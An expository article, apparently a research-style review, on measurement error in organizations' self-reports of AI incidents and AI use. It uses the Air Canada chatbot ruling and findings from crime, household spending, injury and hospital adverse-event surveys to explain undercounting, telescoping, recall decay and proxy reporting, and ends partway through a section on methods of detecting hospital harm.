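# Measurement error in what organizations report about their AI incidents and AI use

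## What can go wrong when an organization reports on itself

Most figures on how organizations use artificial intelligence (AI), and on how often AI systems cause harm, come from self-reports. Statistical offices ask firms what software they use, consultancies poll managers about the past year's AI failures, and some laws require developers to notify a regulator when a system does serious damage. In each case, the organization that holds the information decides what to report. Measurement error is the difference between the resulting figure and the true one. Much of the vocabulary for describing it comes from older research on household spending, crime and workplace injury.

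An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure leads to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Surveys, laws and databases differ on how to separate the two and on what counts as either.

### From a wrong answer to a statistic

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes an error by the airline's support chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot said that a traveller could fly first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket, but the airline's policy excluded applications after travel. Moffatt flew, applied for a refund, and on 5 February 2023 emailed the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days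 later an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The two sides could not settle, and on 14 February 2024 the tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

A count based on the airline's own reports can include this event once, and in the right year, only if someone at the airline first detects it. A wrong refund rule in a fluent sentence doesn't set off an alarm the way a server crash does. The earliest date on which the tribunal's reasons show the airline had the chatbot's words is 5 February, 86 days after the event, and the customer supplied them. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that the companies that build or run a system may be unable to detect some incidents at all, especially those with diffuse effects.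 In those cases, detection depends entirely on the people affected.

Someone at the organization also has to recognize the event as an AI incident, and could just as easily record it as a refund dispute. In the Air Canada case, the Civil Resolution Tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and described a chatbot as "an automated system". It never used the words "artificial intelligence" in its reasons, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was.

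The event then has to stay in a record, or in somebody's memory, under the right date. Even outside observers who had access to the ruling against Air Canada chose different dates. *Incident 639* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that editors compile mainly from news reports, is dated 11 November 2022. The matching entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024), is dated 15 February 2024. A chart of incidents by year would put the same wrong answer in 2022 or 2024, depending on the source.

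Finally, someone at the airline has to disclose the event to a survey, a regulator or the public. This one became public because Moffatt, a customer without a lawyer, pursued an $880 claim to the end. If Moffatt had given up in February 2023, the only record would probably have been a note in the airline's files.

### The reporting chain

The steps fit into one line:

**expected reports = N × d × r × m × s + F**

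- N is the number of true events in the period.
- d is the probability that someone in the organization detects an event.
- r is the probability that someone recognizes a detected event as an AI incident.
- m is the probability that the organization remembers or records a recognized event with the right date.
- s is the probability that it discloses an event that has come this far.
- F is the expected number of reports that should not be in the count: misdated events, duplicates, and events that do not meet the definition.

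Each probability applies only to events that passed the previous step, so multiplying the probabilities gives the capture rate, the share of true events that the instrument records. If every step let through nine events in ten, the instrument would still miss about a third of all events.

Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman (2002), in *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance*, adapted an Australian model in which a workplace injury must pass a series of "filters" before it reaches an official statistic. A worker has to notice the injury, connect it with the job and dare to tell a supervisor. The supervisor has to accept the claim and log it, and the national survey has to sample that log. People inside the firm therefore have to disclose the injury several times before the firm itself reports it. The model also implies that the injuries left at each level are "fewer and more severe", because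 a broken arm gets through filters that stop a sore wrist. This makes reported events a poor guide to what unreported ones are like.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between an AI incident and its entry in a database: detection, attribution to AI, recording, disclosure, capture by the database, and fit with the database's scope. The first four correspond to d, r, m and s. The last two matter for databases that depend on the press, but matter less or not at all when a firm answers a survey or a regulator directly. According to the paper, the biases at these stages "compound multiplicatively".

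A change in the raw count could come from any of the terms. N is the product of how much people use AI systems and how often a given amount of use leads to harm, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that incident counts mix both with the propensity to report. An airline that trains its support staff to flag chatbot errors may well report more incidents next year even if its chatbot has improved. The total can also be correct when the list of incidents behind it is wrong, if F happens to equal the number of missed events.

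The number of incidents, N, is also less certain than it looks. The ruling concerns one customer, but the chatbot may have given other bereaved customers the same answer. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem whether that would count as one incident or one per customer. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that editors repeatedly faced this problem, as well as events with no clear beginning or end. Its example of the second problem is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families. Nobody can say exactly when the faulty components entered the process, and the harm continued after the accusations ended.

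N also depends on whether near misses count as incidents. Suppose Moffatt had followed the chatbot's link to the airline's bereavement page and read the real rule before booking. The database that Paeth and colleagues edit counts such "near harm" events as incidents. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* limits incidents to events that cause actual harm and classifies events that could plausibly lead to harm as "hazards".

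F also has ordinary sources. The OECD monitor gathers news articles about an event for four days, and its operators acknowledge that the system will probably misclassify later articles as a separate event. Coverage can continue for much longer than that. One of the six press reports under AI Incident Database entry 639 dates from 2025, more than a year after the ruling.

### Four errors and where they enter

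**Telescoping** is dating an event wrongly so that it falls inside the reference period, the stretch of time that a question covers. Forward telescoping makes old events look recent. For example, in a March 2024 survey about AI incidents in the previous twelve months, a manager who had just read about the ruling might well include the chatbot's answer of November 2022, which lies outside that period. Such events enter the chain through F. *Respondent strategies for recall of crime victimization incidents* also describes backward telescoping, usually the rarer error, which can push a true event out of the period and so lower m. One defence is bounding, which uses an earlier interview or a marked start date to exclude older events. *Telescoping error in recalled food consumption* (2022) describes an experiment in which some households received two visits, the first of which marked the start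 of the period, and others received only one.

**Recall decay** is the fall in the chance that an event is reported as time since the event grows. If m(t) is the probability of remembering an event t months later, and events occur evenly over a reference period of T months, then m in the chain is the average of m(t) from 0 to T. A longer period lowers that average, but a shorter one yields fewer events, so misdating at the boundary matters more relative to the total. Written records slow the decay, but only for things the organization writes down. In *A Hybrid Response Process Model for Business Surveys*, Willimack and Nichols trace what companies record to the needs of management, regulation and accounting standards. A firm has little reason to keep a log of chatbot errors if none of these calls for one.

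A **proxy respondent** is a person who answers for someone else, or for a whole organization. Every business survey relies on them. *Data Collection Methods in Establishment Surveys* treats the establishment itself as the proper respondent, with a memory spread unevenly among its employees and held partly in records. The accountant who fills in the questionnaire may not know about the screenshot that a support agent saw. Willimack and Nichols add organizational steps to the usual psychological model of answering a question, in which the firm, rather than the survey office, selects the respondent and ranks the task against other work. Proxy reporting mainly affects m, because the respondent cannot retrieve information held elsewhere in the organization. It also affects r when the respondent understands "AI incident" differently from the colleague who handled the case. When several departments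 each return a form, the same event can be reported twice, and the duplicate counts in F.

**Social desirability bias** is answering in the way that looks good to others instead of accurately. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, distinguish three motives: fear of material consequences such as legal penalties, concern about what others will think, and the wish to keep a good opinion of oneself. A company that has had a harmful incident has an obvious material reason not to report it, so the bias lowers s. The bias can also raise a figure, as when a firm that wants to seem modern claims to use AI when it barely does, and that answer is counted in F. Willimack and Nichols describe managers who review a completed form before its release and reconcile it with the company's public figures, which catches mistakes but also gives the organization an extra opportunity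 to remove an awkward answer.

### Events and habits

The same errors affect reports of AI use differently, because an incident is an event with a date and AI use is mostly a habit. The chain still applies if N is the number of organizations that actually use AI, a report is a "yes", and F consists of the organizations that answer "yes" without using it.

Forgetting causes much less error in answers to a yes-or-no question about a habit than in reports of a single incident. Let m be the chance of remembering any one occasion, and suppose that a person used AI n times in the reference period. If the occasions are independent, the chance of forgetting all of them is (1 − m)ⁿ, which shrinks fast as n grows. A daily chatbot user is therefore very unlikely to forget having used one, whereas the chance of forgetting an incident that happened once is 1 − m. Misdating likewise matters mainly for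 borderline users. For example, a firm that tried a tool in spring and dropped it may still report it as current in autumn.

The remaining sources of error are uncertainty about what counts as AI, ignorance of what colleagues do, and the wish to look good or avoid trouble. Questions about frequency add another. Hitczenko (2014), writing about consumer payments, separates questions about a specific period ("last week") from questions about a typical one. Respondents asked about a typical week can't get the dates wrong, but they have to estimate the answer rather than recall it. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of eleven teams in one software organization, uses only self-reported frequencies, with no independent check on behaviour, and cautions against treating infrequent use as non-use.

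### Surveys and reporting regimes

A survey puts the same question to every organization in its sample, and respondents can answer "none". This gives the survey a denominator, because it counts the organizations that answered as well as those that had an incident. A reporting regime receives only the reports that organizations send, and an organization that had no incident sends nothing, just like one that concealed an incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matches 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator, faces a similar ambiguity. When a filing omits a risk that materialized, the incident may have cost the company nothing, or the company may not have disclosed the cost.

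*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) classifies reporting regimes by features that include who reports, whether the law requires them to, whether near misses count, and who learns the reporter's identity. These choices affect different terms of the chain. A legal duty may raise s, and a short deadline leaves people little time to forget, but neither helps with an incident that nobody detected. Letting customers report as well as companies can bring in incidents that the company missed. Wei and Heim also see a conflict between learning from incidents and punishing those responsible, since a company will hesitate to volunteer a report that could lead to a fine.

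Mengesha and colleagues recommend prevalence surveys and data from platforms, rather than incident reporting regimes, for harms that are too common to report case by case or so private that victims will not come forward.

### Response error, sampling error and nonresponse

The chain describes response error, which occurs when an organization gives a wrong answer. Sampling error is the chance difference between a sample and the whole population. For a simple random sample of n firms, of which a share p answers "yes", the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p at one fifth, that is 2 percentage points for 400 firms and 0.2 points for 40,000. Response error does not shrink as the sample grows. If half of the firms with an incident never detected it, both surveys would miss that half, and the larger one would have a narrower margin of error around the wrong figure.

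Nonresponse occurs when an organization chosen for a survey skips a question or doesn't answer at all. It biases an average by the share of nonrespondents multiplied by the difference between respondents and nonrespondents. A low response rate is therefore harmless if the firms that didn't respond resemble those that did, but serious if they didn't respond because they had an incident. In a sample of volunteers, even the share of nonrespondents is unknown. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, for example, surveyed whoever was willing and available, so it has no valid response rate.

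Statisticians can partly correct for nonresponse, when companies don't return the questionnaire, by giving more weight to similar firms that did. A company that returns the questionnaire but leaves out an incident lowers s. To correct for this, statisticians need validation, which means checking the answers against an independent record such as system logs, payments or customer complaints.

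## Crime and spending surveys: forgetting and misdating events

Interviewing the same people twice can reveal some of a survey's errors without any outside record. John Neter and Joseph Waksberg did this in a study of home repairs for the US Census Bureau in 1960 and 1961, and published the results in 1964. In *Response Effects in Surveys*, Sudman and Bradburn (1974) considered their study probably the best single one on telescoping.

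### Home repairs

The experiment compared two kinds of interview with a panel of households. In an unbounded interview, the interviewer asked what repairs and alterations the household had paid for in the past month. In a bounded interview, which was never the household's first, the interviewer went through the jobs reported last time, then asked about jobs since that visit and checked the new answers for repeats. Households reported 40 percent more jobs and 55 percent more spending in unbounded interviews than in bounded ones.

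Some of that gap may be due to fatigue, because every bounded interview was a later one, and people may report less once they are tired of the questions. Neter and Waksberg therefore recalculated the results, assuming that repeated interviewing had led people to leave out some of the smaller jobs. The excess fell to 15 percent for jobs and 39 percent for spending. For jobs of $100 or more, the excess was 56 percent in both calculations, with a standard error of 18 percentage points.

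Neter and Waksberg also compared unbounded reports covering six months with the one-month bounded figures. Assuming repeated interviewing had no effect, the total number of jobs differed by less than 1 percent, but the six-month reports included 20 percent fewer jobs costing under $10 and 32 percent more costing at least $100. Households had forgotten small jobs and misdated large ones, and the two errors almost cancelled out in the total.

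Sudman and Bradburn fitted a forgetting curve to these data and found that reports of jobs under $100 fell at a rate of 0.15 a month, while reports of larger jobs did not fall within six months. They suspected that people remember a finished alteration because they see it every day. They recommended bounding for major expenses and diaries for minor ones, which people are more likely to forget than to misdate. The official US survey of household spending made similar changes in 1972–73. It replaced annual recall with quarterly interviews and added a separate diary survey, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *BLS Handbook of Methods*.

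### Crimes in police files

Before launching a national survey of crime victims, the Census Bureau tested people's memories against police files. It used reverse record checks, in which researchers take victims from an existing record and see whether they mention the event in an ordinary survey interview. The Bureau ran three checks, in Washington, D.C. (March 1970), Baltimore (July 1970) and San Jose (January 1971), with samples of 484, 527 and 620 victims. *The National Crime Survey* (Lehnen and Skogan, 1981) reprints reports on all three. *San Jose Methods Test of Known Crime Victims* (1972), from the forerunner of the Bureau of Justice Statistics, gives a fuller account of the last one.

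The table shows the percentage of interviewed victims who mentioned the crime that the police had on file.

| Crime | Baltimore | San Jose |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 86 | 90 |
| Larceny (theft without force or break-in) | 75 | 81 |
| Robbery | 76 | 76 |
| Rape | not tested | 67 |
| Assault | 36 | 48 |
| All crimes tested | 67 | 74 |

The overall figure in Washington was 81 percent, but interviewers there often had to admit on the telephone that the names came from police records, which may have helped some respondents remember. In San Jose, the interviewers didn't know where the names came from.

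The time since a crime made little difference to whether victims mentioned it at all. In Washington, 86 percent of victims mentioned the crime when it was three months old, and 78 percent did when it was six or eleven months old. In Baltimore, 69 percent did after three months and 64 percent after six. The San Jose report concluded that a twelve-month period was no worse than a six-month one for finding out whether a crime had occurred.

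Among Washington victims who recalled the crime, 85 percent gave the right month after three months, but only 63 percent did after eleven. In San Jose, 67 percent of all interviewed victims both recalled a one-month-old crime and placed it in the right month, but only about a third did so for crimes at least four months old.

The Washington test also measured telescoping directly. The Bureau asked 52 victims of crimes from July and August 1969 only about the period since September, and nine of them (17 percent) reported the crime as having happened in that period. Ten of 48 other victims (21 percent) made the same error when asked about a twelve-month period that began just after the crime.

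The low figures for assault probably have more to do with recognition and disclosure than with memory. San Jose victims mentioned 75 percent of violent crimes by strangers, 58 percent of those by acquaintances and 22 percent of those by relatives. Richard Dodge, who wrote the Washington report, suggested that some victims did not think of a family fight as an assault, while others did not want to discuss it with an interviewer. A "recall rate" from a record check is therefore closer to the reporting chain's r × m × s than to m alone.

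These rates are probably too high for crime in general. Somebody had considered every crime in the samples serious enough to report to the police, and talking to an officer gives people another reason to remember it. The interviewers also reached only 64 to 69 percent of the people on their lists. Most of the others had moved or could not be found, and in the first two cities assault victims were the hardest to reach.

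### The arithmetic of a reference period

Suppose that the chance of recalling an event t months later is e^(−0.1t), so that people lose roughly a tenth of what they still remember each month. If events occur evenly over a period of T months, the average share recalled is

**(1 − e^(−0.1T)) / (0.1T)**

For twelve months, this is 0.699/1.2, or 58 percent. For three months, it is 0.259/0.3, or 86 percent.

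The rate of 0.1 a month is only an illustration, but one early result is close to it. In January 1971, the Census Bureau asked a national sample of 15,000 households about crimes during 1970. According to Lehnen and Skogan's chronology of the survey, respondents placed nearly 80 percent more personal crimes and 55 percent more property crimes in the second half of the year than in the first. Forgetting at a rate of 0.1 a month would make the second half look 82 percent larger (e^0.6 ≈ 1.82). Some respondents must also have moved spring events into the autumn, so the true rate of forgetting was probably lower. Even so, recall fell much faster than it did for crimes in police files, where the curve was nearly flat. Minor crimes that nobody reported to the police would explain the difference, since people also forgot small repairs but not large ones.

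The effect of misdating is simpler to calculate. If everyone remembers events as one month more recent than they were, people asked about the past twelve months will report thirteen months of events, an excess of about 8 percent. If the question covers only two weeks, a shift of just one week adds 50 percent. In general, a shift of δ increases the count for a period of length T by a fraction δ/T.

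Sudman and Bradburn compare this to a problem in crop surveys. Field workers who were unsure where a plot ended tended to count the plants at the edge as inside it, and the overstatement was larger for smaller plots. They think that in both cases people in doubt would rather give too much information than too little.

The next table combines the two errors. It uses the same forgetting curve, with a forward shift of one week for the two-week period and one month for the others. Figures are rounded percentages of the true number of events.

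| Reference period | True events reported | Outside events added | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 98 | 47 | 145 |
| 3 months | 86 | 24 | 110 |
| 6 months | 75 | 9 | 84 |
| 12 months | 58 | 2 | 61 |

The three-month total is only 10 percent too high because two larger errors partly offset each other. The survey misses 14 percent of the true events, and more than a fifth of its reports concern events from before the period. Perfect bounding would reduce the third column to zero, which would greatly improve the two-week and three-month figures but make little difference to the twelve-month one, where forgetting is the main problem. Shortening the period without bounding it mostly replaces forgetting with misdating.

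Real respondents don't all shift events by the same amount. Most of the Washington victims did not move theirs into the period at all, and dating errors tend to grow with the age of the event. Sudman and Bradburn model this growth with a logarithm, so the absolute error rises more slowly than the length of the period, and the relative error is still larger for short periods.

### Bounding and screening in the crime survey

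The national survey began in July 1972 with a six-month reference period. The record checks had found that victims were no more likely to mention a crime when asked about the past six months than about the past twelve. The arguments for six months were therefore more accurate dates and earlier results, though it required a larger sample. Interviewers returned to each address every six months and used the previous interview to bound each new one, a method the Bureau of Justice Statistics still uses.

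A household's first interview has no earlier one to bound it. Until 2006, according to RTI International (2014), the survey used the first interview only to bound the second and excluded it from the published estimates. Lehnen and Skogan report that, in tallies from early 1973, victimization rates were about 35 percent higher in unbounded interviews than in bounded ones.

Telescoping probably explains only part of that 35 percent. If people bring forward 17 percent of the crimes from the two months before a six-month period, as in Washington, they add about a third of a month's crimes to the count, or 6 percent. The effect could be larger, because some crimes will come from further back and people may date minor crimes less accurately than those they took to the police. But fatigue probably explains some of the gap, as it may have with home repairs. RTI International lists it as a separate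 source of error in the crime survey.

Bounding also does not help with crimes that respondents never mention. To find those, the survey depends on its screening questions, the opening list meant to prompt people to recall each relevant event. The Washington test asked two general questions, one about property crimes and one about personal crimes, followed by a series of specific questions with examples. The specific questions uncovered 145 more incidents. Of these, 38 were attempted burglaries and car thefts that the general questions were not designed to capture, but the general questions should have captured the other 107.

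A later redesign went further. The National Academies describe new prompts that included emotions a crime might cause, such as anger or fear. The designers wanted respondents to report more incidents, and they wanted to structure recall so that differences between respondents would affect the results less. They ran a national pretest of the new questions in 1989, with three rounds of interviews. Better prompts can raise the count even if crime stays the same, so counts from before and after a change of questionnaire are not directly comparable. For another new version, the Bureau of Justice Statistics planned to give about half of the households in its 2024 sample the old questionnaire and half the new one. The difference between the two halves would estimate the effect of the questionnaire.

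### Injuries over one, three and twelve months

Injury surveys face the same choice of period, usually without bounding. *Incidence of Physical Injuries in a Rural Community in Sri Lanka* counted 85 major injuries in a year among 1,029 people. Respondents placed 29 of them in the month before the interview and 56 in the other eleven months. Multiplying the last month by twelve would give 348 injuries, four times the reported total. If people forgot injuries at a rate of 0.1 a month, only about 12 of the 85 should fall in the last month. Forgetting alone would explain the pattern only if people forgot about a third of their major injuries every month, which is hard to believe. Telescoping into the last month probably contributed, though the numbers are small and the season may also have mattered.

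*Modelling memory decay after injuries using household survey data from Khartoum State* likewise found that injury rates in Sudan fell as the recall period grew longer. It also found relatively few road traffic injuries immediately before the interview, and suggests that people may have dated recent ones too early. This is the opposite of the usual forward telescoping, so a correction that assumes forward telescoping would make such data worse.

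People forget severe injuries more slowly than minor ones. According to *Baby walker injury, disability, and death in a high-income middle eastern country*, a US study by Harel and colleagues found minimal memory loss for injuries that led to at least a day in bed, a missed school day, surgery or a hospital stay. *Characteristics of Fitness-Related Injuries in The Netherlands* accordingly advises recall periods of one to three months for overall injury rates, but accepts twelve months for severe, rare injuries.

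Forgetting can distort comparisons as well as totals. *Injury morbidity in an urban and a rural area in Tanzania* used a twelve-month recall period, and the same researchers had earlier found that rural respondents forgot injuries faster than urban ones. When they repeated the analysis with only the last three months, most associations between injuries and risk factors changed little, but the effect of where people lived, which the longer period had partly hidden, became stronger. A comparison between companies would have the same problem if some kept better records than others.

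### Answering for the rest of the household

Interviewing one adult about everyone in a household is cheaper than interviewing each person. Alongside the San Jose record check, the Census Bureau compared the two methods in a general sample of about 11,000 households in San Jose and Dayton, Ohio. In a random half of the households, each eligible member answered individually, while in the other half whoever was available answered for everyone. Households where people answered for themselves reported 57 percent of all crimes in the raw data, about a third more than the others. In the final estimates, they reported 24 percent more simple assaults, 53 percent more aggravated assaults and 73 percent more attempted assaults.

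Car theft showed almost no difference. A missing car affects the whole household, and interviewers in both halves asked about it only once per household. The person who answers the door may not know that someone else in the household was assaulted outside the home. Interviewers also noticed that respondents who had to answer for several relatives soon began answering "no" for everyone else too.

The experiment shows that individual interviews yield more reports, but it had no records to check them against. The interviews were unbounded and covered twelve months, so each additional respondent could also add misdated crimes. Part of the gap may therefore come from errors by people answering for themselves.

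Other studies found little or no difference between proxy reports and self-reports. In the Baltimore record check, interviewers accepted a proxy only as a last resort, and 65 percent of the 17 proxies mentioned the crime in the police file, compared with 67 percent of all respondents. Seventeen proxies are too few to support a conclusion, and the police already knew about all of these crimes. Neter and Waksberg's experiment, which is better evidence, found no significant differences whether the head of the household, the wife, the couple together or any knowledgeable adult reported the repairs. After reviewing many such studies, Sudman and Bradburn concluded that reports about other household members were only slightly less accurate than self-reports for important events such as hospital stays.

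Most of these results seem to be explained by whether the proxy knew about the event. Sudman and Bradburn examined an experiment that compared reported purchases with a department store's records. The interviewers spoke mainly to housewives, and the estimated share of purchases that could be reported with no time to forget them was about 0.9 for furniture and major appliances, but only 0.5 for car supplies and services. Sudman and Bradburn attribute the lower share to other family members buying many of the car supplies without telling the housewife. Even parents can lack this kind of knowledge. *Epidemiology of Unintentional Child Injuries in the Makwanpur District of Nepal* warns that adults may not know what a child was doing when an injury occurred, and cites large discrepancies when someone other than the mother answers. One person answering for a firm can likewise report only the events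 they know about.

### Tickets, logs and staff who leave

Companies keep written records more often than households do, and the dates on support tickets or server logs prevent much of the misdating. Sudman and Bradburn found that consulting records reduces misdating in household surveys but has little or no effect on omissions. Prompting respondents with specific examples brings out more events but does not correct their dates. A survey of firms would therefore need both methods.

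*Availability of Respondent Provided Financial Records to Supplement Self-Reports of Household Expenditures* (Geisen, Lau and colleagues, 2016) notes that respondents often cannot supply records for every item a survey covers. The Census Bureau had the same difficulty with businesses. In April 1970, it visited about 500 randomly selected businesses and other organizations in Cleveland and Akron, Ohio, to see what records they kept of robbery, burglary, shoplifting, employee theft, vandalism and other crimes. According to Lehnen and Skogan's chronology, only robbery and burglary could be measured adequately, and whether an organization kept records was unrelated to its size or line of business. A chatbot's wrong answers resemble shoplifting more than burglary, in that they are hard to measure adequately.

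The date in a log can also mislead, because it usually shows when somebody opened the ticket, not when the incident happened. In the Air Canada case, a ticket opened on the day of Moffatt's email would have dated the chatbot's answer almost three months too late.

If nobody logged an event, the organization can lose all knowledge of it when an employee leaves. Suppose that only one employee knows about each incident and that a fifth of the staff leave each year at a steady rate. By the end of a twelve-month reference period, the organization would have lost knowledge of about 10 percent of the period's incidents, before counting any ordinary forgetting. Households have no close equivalent, because a burglary victim usually still remembers the burglary.

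Bounding may work better for companies than for households. When a family moves out, the new occupants have no previous interview to serve as a boundary, but a company's previous return is still valid after its staff change, so a new compliance officer can compare this year's incidents with last year's list.

The recall rates themselves do not apply to AI incidents. San Jose's 74 percent comes from people who had experienced a crime, recognized it and, in most cases, called the police. Nobody has drawn a comparable sample of known AI incidents from independent records and asked the companies about them in an ordinary survey.

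## Hospitals: the harm that incident reports leave out

Auditors have done this for hospitals. The Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has twice identified harmful events in patients' medical records and asked the hospitals whether their incident systems contained them. An event could enter these audits even if nobody had reported it, unlike a crime in the police files.

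### Tracing 302 events

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) uses a random sample of 780 from the roughly one million Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Medicare is the public insurance program that mainly covers older Americans. Nurses and medical coders first looked for warning signs, such as a diagnosis that was absent on admission. Physicians then read the records of 420 cases and found 302 harm events. Of these, 128 were serious, with consequences such as a longer stay, permanent injury or death. The other 174 needed treatment but did no lasting harm.

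An event did not have to involve a mistake to count. The OIG's later wording, quoted in BenefitsPRO (2025), defines harm as "any undesirable clinical outcome" that was not caused by the underlying disease and that comes from medical care or occurs in a health care setting. The definition includes failures to provide needed care.

The auditors then wrote to the 195 hospitals involved. They identified the patient and the stay, described the event, and asked whether an incident reporting system had captured it. They requested documents if the answer was yes and an explanation if it was no. Replies came from 189 hospitals and covered 293 events. All 189 had an incident reporting system, but the systems had captured only 40 of the events, or 14 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 10 to 18 percent).

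The hospitals' incident reporting systems were no more likely to capture serious harm than temporary harm. They had captured 13 percent of the serious events, 14 percent of the events that caused temporary harm, and only two of the 18 events that led to permanent disability or death. In the filter model of workplace injuries, severe cases get through more easily, so the capture rate should have been higher for serious events.

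The type of event made more difference. Staff had reported all five falls with injury, but none of the 24 cases in which a patient received too much intravenous fluid. A fall happens at a definite moment and hospitals train their staff to report it, while fluid overload builds up gradually and can look like the illness getting worse. Some administrators told the auditors they worried that underreporting could steer safety work toward falls and away from slower harms such as blood clots.

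### The 2025 follow-up

The OIG repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018. Its report *Adverse Events in Hospitals* describes the new chart review, in which nurses again screened the charts and physicians made the final judgment. The OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* covers what the hospitals had on file. The table combines the 2012 figures with those in Maxwell's companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), and in Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

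| | 2012 audit | 2025 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Patients left hospital in | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Patients in the sample | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events found in charts | 302 | 299 |
| Events with an answer from the hospital | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 14% | 35% |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | – | 16% |
| Systems that counted | Incident reporting systems | Incident reporting and other surveillance systems |
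| Time between event and question | About 2 years | 4 to 5 years |

Hospitals missed about half of the 266 harm events and captured 94. The auditors could not tell whether the remaining 16 percent were in any system, so the capture rate lies between 35 and 51 percent. If the unclear events resemble the rest, it is about 42 percent.

The two audits did not count the same thing, so the difference between this figure and the 14 percent from 2012 is not reliable evidence of a large improvement. According to Fierce Healthcare, most of the captured events in the 2025 audit came to light through a review of medical records (54 percent) or real-time patient monitoring (40 percent). In the 2012 audit, 18 of the 34 administrators interviewed said that their hospitals also reviewed medical records, but the OIG treated this as separate from incident reporting. The difference is one of degree, because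 the earlier audit did accept some specialized records, such as infection logs.

A rough calculation shows that staff reporting of events noticed in ordinary care could have improved, stayed the same or become worse between the 2012 and 2025 audits. In the 2012 audit, nurses had discovered 24 of the 40 captured events during ordinary care, which is 8 percent of all 293 events. In the 2025 audit, at most 46 percent of the 94 captured events, or about 43, could have come to light without record review or monitoring. That is 16 percent of all 266 events, but the figure would be only 2 percent if record review and monitoring never found the same event.

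The longer delay has the opposite effect, since a hospital is more likely to have lost a record after five years than after two. The OIG's descriptions also differ. Maxwell writes that the change "suggests improvement", while the overview page *Adverse Events* calls the newer results similar to those from more than a decade earlier. Hospitals probably had a larger share of the harm on record somewhere in 2018 than in 2008, but these audits are not good evidence that their staff had become more willing to report it.

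### Why the events were missing

The 2012 auditors asked administrators whether they would have expected staff to report each event that was missing from the incident reports. Of all harmful events, 62 percent went unreported and were of a kind that staff probably did not think reportable. Another 25 percent also went unreported, although staff commonly reported events of that kind.

Administrators said that events in the larger group often involved no visible error, or that staff regarded the harm as an expected side effect. They said some events did little damage or happened so often that nobody thought of them as incidents. For instance, staff had reported only one of 17 catheter-related events, although catheters are a common cause of harm.

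The 2025 explanations are similar. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* reports that staff did not consider 46 percent of the missed events to be harm and could not distinguish 20 percent from the patient's disease. For 16 percent (18 percent in Fierce Healthcare), staff said that capturing such events was not standard practice. Several hospitals required a report only if the harm led to serious injury or death, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*.

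The next table groups these explanations by step in the reporting chain. It converts the 2012 figures from shares of all events to shares of uncaptured events, so that both columns have the same base.

| Step | Explanation | 2012 audit (%) | 2025 audit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (d) | Harm appeared after the patient left | 6 | 4 |
| Recognition (r) | Staff or hospital rules did not treat it as reportable harm | 63 | 82 |
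| Recording (m) | Staff or systems should have captured it | 28 | 8 |
| – | Other or no explanation | 3 | 6 |

Some of the boundaries between the table's categories are debatable. If staff cannot tell a complication from the disease, they may not have detected an event at all. A nurse may also know that a patient was harmed but not report it because the hospital's rules do not require it. The table counts this omission under recognition because the hospital's definition of an event is narrower than the auditors'.

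The recording step loses more than the table suggests. In the 2012 audit, 38 percent of harmful events were either captured or of a commonly reported kind. Hospitals had captured only 14 percent of all harmful events, so staff reported little more than a third of those that administrators would have expected them to report. Administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed that a colleague would file the report.

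These explanations are themselves self-reports, and mostly proxy reports, in which an administrator explained years later what a nurse had probably thought. "Staff did not realize" is also a more comfortable answer than "staff were afraid of the consequences", which is not among the listed reasons. The share of events that staff recognized but kept quiet about could therefore be higher than reported.

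### Reports to the authorities

At the disclosure step, s, hospitals report events from their own systems to a regulator. Maxwell found that 15 of the 94 captured events fell under a state or federal reporting requirement, and that hospitals had reported five of them. That is a third, though 15 is a small number.

Hospitals may fail to report harm for reasons other than concealment. One hospital did not report an intestinal infection because its staff believed the patient had arrived with it. The OIG's physicians found it had developed more than three days after admission. In another case, a patient died after a five-day delay in urgent surgery, and the hospital could not confirm whether anyone had told the state. The auditors counted "don't know" as not reported, so some of the events they counted this way may have been reported.

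The losses before this step matter more. Maxwell also cites an earlier OIG study of the October 2008 events, which found that 35 of the 293 met state reporting requirements. Hospitals had reported only three of the 293 to the states. Even if all three were among the 35, fewer than one in ten reportable events reached the authorities. The hospitals had not identified most of these events.

### Three methods on the same patients

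*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared voluntary reports with two other ways of finding harm, using 795 records of adults admitted to three large US hospitals in October 2004. All three hospitals had well-established safety programs, so their staff should have been better than average at reporting.

Automated screening used the Patient Safety Indicators, a set of rules for searching the diagnosis codes on discharge records. In trigger-based review, trained reviewers looked through each chart for clues, such as an abnormal laboratory result or an antidote to a drug, and investigated further when they found one. A physician then confirmed whether the patient had come to harm.

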